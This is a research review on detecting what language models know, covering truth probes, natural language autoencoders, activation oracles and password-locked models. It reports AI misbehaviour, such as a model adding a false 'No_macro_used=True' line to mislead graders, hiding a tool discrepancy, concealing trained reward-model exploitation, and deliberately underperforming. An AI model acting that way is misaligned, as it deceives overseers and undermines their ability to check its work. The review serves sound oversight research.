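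The dispute then depends on how many truth-like features a model contains. In a 2022 essay, Burns suggested that there would be few enough to list, so people could work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but that the next most prominent one need not be truth.

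Adding more rules of logic would not solve the problem either, according to Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. For any statement $x$ and any property $C$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } C) + \Pr(\text{not } x, \text{ or not } C) = 1.$$

A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can therefore give coherent probabilities. A coherence test rules out some alternatives to truth, but many others would pass it.

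### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained with labels failed on simple negations. They trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes classified new statements about science, such as "The earth orbits the sun", with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%. CCS scored 50% to 57% on similar statements. In two of the three layers they tested, it had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence was negated.

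*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replies that a probe's success on negated statements may depend more on the language model than on the probe. It tested models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. According to a summary by Poulis and colleagues, the probes generalised well to simple logical changes, but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for plain statements about cities. From the fourth of 32 layers onwards, these probes were almost perfect on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC near 0. They worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, regardless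 of what the sentence says about them. A probe on those layers would then score "Paris is not in France" as high as "Paris is in France".

This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. LLaMA 30b may have represented negation poorly, or its last layers may have served mainly to predict the next word. Either way, negation now looks like a problem only in certain models and layers.

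Levinstein and Herrmann raise another objection, which would still apply to better models. They imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster makes good predictions by reversing each tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions. A probe could extract correct answers from a model in a similar way, which would make it useful for answering questions but misleading as a lie detector. The forecaster's method would also stop working if the uncle were sometimes right about unfamiliar stocks.

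### Alice and Bob

A probe trained on a truthful model could learn either which answer is right or which answer the model is about to give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob.

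The 96 quirky models came from training each of 8 base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Bob's errors were systematic. In the addition dataset, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he would reject 37 + 15 = 52 and accept 37 + 15 = 62. He judged whether a city was in the northern hemisphere by whether it was east of Greenwich. Other datasets covered subjects such as authors, science questions and product reviews.

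The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}},$$

where $\text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}$ comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his prompts and $\text{AUC}_{\text{Alice}}$ from one trained to predict the correct answers on hers. In a stricter test, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. Sums were harder if the smaller number was larger, for instance, and questions about cities were harder if the city had fewer people. The table shows the average share of the gap recovered.

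| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, both answers to each question | 89% | 75% | Not tested |
| With labels, question only | 81% | 68% | Not tested |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |

In the stricter test, the best probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice. The models still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one, and probes could find it on questions harder than any they were trained on. This is the best evidence that a probe can act more like a direct translator than a copy of the model's output. The result also depended on the layer, because probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answers instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions. They needed no examples of Bob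 to make this choice.

When CCS learned from all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, its recovery fell from 54% to 15% (last column of the table). This weakens the main reason to use a method without labels, which is that it can learn directly from the questions people can't answer. CCS was also more sensitive to the wording of the prompts. In Mistral 7B, varying the wording reduced its recovery in the stricter test from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%.

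Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when not to trust a model, rather than find the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any new question whose outputs formed an unusual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar name, but it did worse on three datasets where the two characters' answers barely differed, which suggests that it also responded to the change in behaviour.

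The experiment is easier than the real problem in two ways. The name in the prompt marks exactly when the model will be untruthful, and the researchers trained the correct answers into the model alongside the wrong ones. The "hard" sums are also hard only for the model. Anyone with a calculator can check them, so a probe that had learned what a careful person would conclude would also have passed the test.

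### New subjects and larger models

Poulis and colleagues made questions harder by adding steps. Probes that worked on plain facts worked much less well on statements that require counting over a list of cities or doing several operations in a row, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Probes could also read the truth of such statements only from later layers. Mallen and colleagues had mostly made questions harder by using larger numbers or more obscure subjects, which kept the kind of judgement the same. A probe's success on harder questions of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that it will work on questions that require new steps. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to assess whether each statement is correct changed the truth directions considerably and could improve their transfer between factual tasks.

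Evidence on whether probes transfer between subjects is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on any one of three sets of factual questions also worked on the other two, but that probes for most other pairs of tasks did not transfer. Most pairs of the truth directions that the probes learned had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. The paper calls these directions nearly orthogonal, although 60 degrees is well short of a right angle.

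A model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one subject fails on another, because the probe may have learned a mixture of truth and some feature of the subject it was trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence for this from Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, and a probe trained on another kind of lie ranked ordinary statements worse than chance (AUC 0.28). But one probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so directions that work across these subjects exist.

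This solution requires labelled examples of every kind of falsehood the probe has to detect, and the same paper suggests that training can create new kinds. Probes carried over between sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods much better in models that had only gone through pretraining than in chat models. The later training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, so training that leads a model to flatter people may also keep a probe from detecting its flattery.

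Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. The extra classes matter when nobody can check the answer, because the model may not have the answer either, and a probe with only two classes will still classify the statement as true or false.

Larger models seem easier to probe. Mallen and colleagues recovered more of the gap from more capable base models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all four of their lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, improved with the model's capability. But that result covers models prompted to lie, not the harder case of models trained to lie.

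### Thinking, errors and tools

Thinking at length may make a model's assessment of its own answers easier for a probe to detect. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained to think at length. Probes were better at predicting whether the thinking model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. However, the thinking model writes much more text before each answer, often including checks, so the probes may have detected a conclusion that the model had already written down.

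In the arithmetic experiments by Goel and colleagues, thinking made almost no difference to a probe's ability to detect planted errors. The probe's AUC in Qwen3-4B changed by at most 0.004. With thinking, the model's accuracy on problems with an error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, but its accuracy on problems without one also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%. Since thinking usually helps with arithmetic, the test may have handled the long outputs badly.

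These experiments also show that a reliable error detector may do little to improve a model's answers. When models redid the step before an alarm, the share of problems that set off the alarm fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, so the probe was responding to the error. Yet the final answers were no more accurate, because the models spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. Letting the probe choose among several continuations worked slightly better. In Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and spoiled none, but four is too few to establish much.

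*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of knowledge, which is what a request requires. It classifies requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change something in the world. For example, working out an 18% tip on an $85 dinner and entering the total in an expense report needs no outside information, but it needs processing and changes a record. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the models were shown four examples and asked to classify the same requests, they got all three right for only 54% to 69%.

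Much of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' own may come from the probes' training on the labels rather than from unused knowledge. A classifier that only counted words got 83% of the requests right, which is also far better than the models' own answers. Like the probes, it had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had only instructions and four examples. The labels follow conventions that a model could easily misapply, such as classifying "find a hotel" by its literal verb even if the user plans to book one. The probes' advantage over the word counter, about 9 to 12 percentage points, is better evidence of information in the activations.

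Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One was about a report called "Current Stock" that listed 44 cables, and the question was how many cables it listed. "Current stock" suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the word counter's fell to 39%. The probes had learned more than surface wording but still relied on it heavily, even though all the answers were easy to check.

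### Questions nobody can check

The SmartVault problem applies to probes too. If people can label only statements that experts judge correctly, a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks expert belief will score the same on every test, even if the test is larger, harder or on a new subject. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could be mistaken for truth in this way, such as being easy to verify online or acceptable to say in public.

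Researchers can still rule out many of these alternatives one at a time:

| What the probe might track | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Whether a sentence contains "not" | Negated versions of the same statements |
| Someone's opinion in the prompt | The same question with a different opinion |
| The answer the model is about to give | Models trained to answer wrongly |
| Common belief | Popular misconceptions |
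| Expert belief | Questions that experts get wrong |

The tests with negation and opinions work even on questions that nobody can answer. A truth probe's verdict should reverse when the statement is negated, and should stay the same when Alice's opinion changes. A probe that fails these tests is not tracking truth, although one that passes may still be tracking some other consistent set of beliefs. (Whether the model itself uses the direction is a separate matter, which researchers can test by changing the activations.)

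Testing whether a probe tracks expert belief rather than truth is harder, because someone has to find out that the experts are wrong. One approach, which researchers call sandwiching, uses labellers who know less than the model and judges who know more. Researchers could train a probe on non-specialists' labels, including their mistakes, and then test it on questions that non-specialists get wrong and specialists can answer. If the probe's outputs matched the specialists' answers, that would be good evidence that it doesn't just reproduce the beliefs of the people who labelled its training data. Researchers could also record a probe's outputs on questions that no one can answer yet, such as the results of experiments still under way, and score them later. This would test a probe beyond current expert knowledge, but only on questions that people eventually answer.

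Probes also need a harder test than the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues suggest training models on human feedback that contains mistakes, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are reliable, and checking whether a probe catches the mistakes the model has learned. They also describe a worse case, in which a model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check. There would then be no truthful "Alice" examples to train a probe on, even though every answer in the training data was correct.

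Mallen and colleagues point out that an imperfect probe can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the model and of human judges. Suppose that a person and a probe each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. But if the probe has learned to predict what people believe, it will make the same mistakes as the person, and their agreement will not make an answer more likely to be right.

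## Can a model's internal states be put into plain language?

Researchers can train one language model to describe another's activations in plain words. The descriptions sometimes reveal things that the second model leaves out of its answers, but they also contain many invented details, so a single description is weak evidence until another method supports it.

A linear probe tests for one property, such as whether a statement is true, and someone has to choose that property in advance. A plain-language description of a model's activations can reveal something nobody thought to test for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well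 before such a reply began, and in one conversation even before the user mentioned vodka. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. Each consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

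1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token in one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and computes a new list of numbers.
4. A program measures how close the new numbers are to the original ones, and training adjusts both copies to bring them closer.

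Nobody has to label what the activations mean. The reconstructor can learn directly from the original activations, which serve as the correct answers. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to closer reconstructions more likely.

If $h$ is the original list of activations, $\bar h$ the average list and $R(z)$ the list rebuilt from description $z$, the share of variation explained is

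$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

This is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Untrained copies write nonsense because they can't read activations. The researchers therefore started by training the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading the text would be "thinking" about. A penalty later kept the verbalizer from drifting far from this starting point.

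In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". To test whether the two were connected, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although some of the lines were garbled. The original description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

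### Why a close match does not guarantee a true description

Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer described every text about Norway as a text about Peru, and the reverse. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions would learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

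In practice, both copies start with the ordinary meanings of words, which makes a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The match became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the meaning of the text. But this test can't detect false statements, because a false description such as "a text about Peru" is still false when translated faithfully into French.

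In a more direct experiment, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner first trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to make implausible claims, then gave it the full training (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). It ended up explaining 0.68 of the variation, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder. The full training didn't correct the implausible claims, and it reduced the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

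A true description can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when all activations have length 1, the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve for a given description is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2 with or without it.

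### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used these descriptions to look for signs that the model recognised its safety tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to do so, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

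To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted the response as test-aware if another model judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97%.

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. It was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. The researchers examined 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions and found two positives, both in conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven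 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

One description in 50 was enough to count toward these percentages, so they don't measure the model's own estimate of the chance that it is in a test. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion often left it out.

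Besides comparing tests with ordinary use, the researchers checked the measure in two other ways. They made a list of numbers that represented awareness of being in a test, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added the list, and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote test prompts to look more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound into a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. The rate of measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

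The first of these added checks is weaker because a verbalizer may simply describe whatever the researchers added. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but also makes the text look less like an exam. Some descriptions counted as test-aware mentioned only that a task matched the format of SWE-bench, which a model could recognise without concluding anything about its own situation. The checks are therefore good evidence that activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence of what the model believed.

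### Is the silence disuse or concealment?

When a model working on a SWE-bench task doesn't mention that the bug comes from a benchmark, it probably isn't leaving knowledge unused in the sense defined here. The user wants the bug fixed, and knowing where it comes from doesn't improve the fix. The model probably isn't concealing anything either, unless it stays silent because of who would read the remark.

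In the blackmail test, the suspicion may have influenced the model's decision to behave well. If so, it used the knowledge without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that this can happen in a simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public service.

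Another case is closer to the sales report example. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which the user would have wanted to know about. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from this that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. If so, the discrepancy was something the model knew but did not use, although the mention of deception leaves some doubt.

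The best evidence of concealment comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Its instructions for a programming task prohibited macros (short commands that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to the program. According to the descriptions of its internal states, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. The false statement is visible in the output, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the descriptions alone.

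A proper test for concealment must vary who would learn of the model's suspicion and what would follow from it, and none of these experiments did. It would also help to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that a model might only work this out when asked, or might not answer honestly. These are good reasons not to use the question to measure what the model represented earlier, but it would still be informative if the model denied it to some audiences and not to others.

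### The auditing benchmark

Anthropic also tested whether descriptions could reveal a motive that researchers had planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

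With access to descriptions but not to the training documents, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other tools for reading activations. The descriptions gave no benefit when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a simple search found the fictional study.

The source of the knowledge is also uncertain, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model and its own parameters already contained information about the study. It may have added some of that information instead of reading it from the activations. The choice of layer mattered too. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so failing to find a motive in one layer doesn't show that the model has none.

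### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can also train a model to answer specific questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *LatentQA* with 16,732 questions and answers. Their examples came from conversations in which the assistant had received an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The researchers knew the instruction, so they knew the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone. They trained a second model to answer such questions from the assistant's activations. Early tests of such models stayed close to the training data, so they didn't show how well the method handles other kinds of questions.

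To find out, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about 1 million examples of three kinds. They used 64,000 examples from Pan and colleagues, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after a given point. An activation oracle receives activations $v$ at placeholder tokens in its prompt, where they change its own activations $h$ to

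$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The scaling gives every added list the same magnitude as the oracle's own activations, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without a separate adjustment for each layer.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built. When the prompt demanded the secret, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the secret instruction, it scored 59, compared with 52. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data did about as well as the best earlier methods. But on one of the three kinds of secret, letting the secret-keeping model complete a user's message still worked better than the oracle.

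An oracle might succeed just by reconstructing the text that produced the activations. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then used a prompt that contained only a person's name, so the facts were in the parameters but not in the text. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The open models answered more than 80% when asked directly. An oracle can therefore recover some stored facts that aren't in the text, but asking the model directly works much better if it is willing to answer.

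A question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) partly addressed this by asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment", then reversing the two words and averaging the results. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly without showing uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed four parts of the training method to reduce problems such as invented or vague answers, but the oracles' abilities improved only marginally.

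### A second persona in the same model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a second persona to a model to review the model's answers. The persona is a small set of extra parameters that stay switched off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer. The researchers trained such personas on 28,321 examples covering 11 topics, including sycophancy and harmful requests.

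Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the examples by writing tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. The second set might, for instance, tell a model not to upset an essay's author. Claude then compared the model's two answers and wrote first-person reviews, each ending in PASS or FAIL. It mattered that Claude knew both sets of instructions. If any reader of the answer could have written the reviews, a persona trained on them might learn only to imitate that reader, like the human simulator in the SmartVault.

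The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit the same fictional biases as the Haiku model and to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
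| Second persona, active while rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Second persona, using the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The ordinary Llama's 72.2% is a weak baseline because it had no training in reviewing answers. A fairer baseline would have the same training but no knowledge of the biases. Still, the personas often named the specific bias and sometimes the fictional Oxford study, which no reader could have inferred from the answer alone. The best version processed the conversation again with its extra parameters switched on, so it didn't use the exact activations behind the original answer. Its success is better evidence that the model had stored the biases than that the persona could read what the model was computing as it wrote the original answer.

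Dietz and colleagues tried to separate latent knowledge from surface cues by pairing answers with the wrong instructions. This lowered a Gemma model's performance by 9.2 percentage points when it had trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on answers from a Qwen model, whose intentions it had no access to. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to latent knowledge. This estimate is rough because it assumes that surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers.

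On topics left out of training, a persona for Qwen3-14B was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. Personas were very bad at detecting invented statistics unless trained on examples of them, perhaps because a model can make up a number without representing it as false.

### How often are the descriptions invented?

The main weakness of natural language autoencoders is that their descriptions often contain made-up details. Lek and colleagues split descriptions from Anthropic's four public autoencoders into separate claims and checked each claim against the model's input text. One input gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

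| Model described | Anthropic's public version | Retrained with the same method | Retrained with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Not tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a correct statement about the model's suspicions would also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them. The descriptions were still informative. Another model, given only a description from one of the public versions, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

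Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were true more often than specific details. A description might correctly identify the subject as Korean history but name a source that the text never cites. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true statement from a description usually made the rebuilt activations worse than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. All these checks concern statements about the text, which people can verify by reading it. Reading the text can't verify a statement about what the model suspects or intends, so researchers need independent evidence, as they had for the tool that returned 492.

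With more training, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's experiments and rose in those of Lek and colleagues as the match improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activations and rewards a description for helping the reconstructor remove it. In the example with four directions, "left or right" now earns a reward, because it rules out "up" when the noisy activation could be either "up" or "right". The descriptions remained about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

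In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) instead used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Using these rewards only in a short final stage made the claims considerably more accurate and left most other abilities intact.

### What the descriptions can and cannot reveal

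Bazzani and Mossing also ran the most direct test of whether descriptions bring out knowledge that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Such information helps a model predict the next word, but chatbot training gives the model little practice in stating it.

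The comparison used accuracy, so part of this gain may come from misplaced thresholds like those Villuri and colleagues found. The verbalizer may also draw inferences that Qwen had not made. The gap was specific to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

In another of their tests, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest passages triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time, but the detection rate varied widely between training runs. With longer training, the descriptions kept matching the activations better but became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

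Descriptions have been less successful at explaining why a model behaves as it does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with output from natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone, although all three tools had helped with models trained to hide something.

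The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6% of cases. A reader could learn that Gemma's activations represented "max", "min" and a range of numbers, and still not know that renaming the inputs would prevent the mistake.

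## Which prompts and training methods make a model use what it knows?

A few correct examples are often enough to make a model use an ability it otherwise wouldn't use. When nobody can supply correct examples, labels from a weaker model or from the model itself can work almost as well on standard tests. These labels fail when some other pattern is more salient to the model than the right answer.

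### Changing the prompt

Small details of a prompt can keep a model from using an ability it has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For a task like translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not.

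Hints, worked examples and room to think are all reasonable ways to get a model to use what it knows. Worked examples can help just by adjusting a model's threshold between YES and NO, and thinking helps models recall stored facts. Larger models need less help of this kind. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested prompts with zero and five solved examples on seven language tasks. Most model sizes did poorly with either prompt, but for the largest models, five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

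### A few correct demonstrations

If no known prompt works, developers can fine-tune the model on correct answers. To find out how much of this training it takes to bring out a hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models. They trained the models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, one DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs about as badly as a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

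On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level in mathematics recovered performance on the others. This is encouraging, because people can often check only the easier problems. It even largely worked when each subject had its own password, although the results for exam questions varied by subject. But one round of training had suppressed all these abilities in much the same way, so reversing the suppression for some problems may have reversed it for the rest. Knowledge that goes unused for many separate reasons might be harder to recover.

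Poor demonstrations recovered much less of the locked models' performance. When the researchers trained the models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the models did better than Llama 7B but usually stayed far below their performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. This is a problem for safety tests, where the best available demonstrations may come from people or models less capable than the one being tested. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider its low scores weaker evidence for that reason.

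Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise correct answers, but no demonstrations. In password-locked models, it recovered most of the ability to write programs and to criticise faulty ones. It worked less well for mathematics because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It did not improve a model that produced random tokens when the password was missing.

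These hidden abilities were probably easier to recover than natural ones, perhaps because Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained each model to do its task well. They also trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though still not much.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

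Sometimes the people who label training data get many of the answers wrong. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this problem by using a small model in place of the unreliable people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

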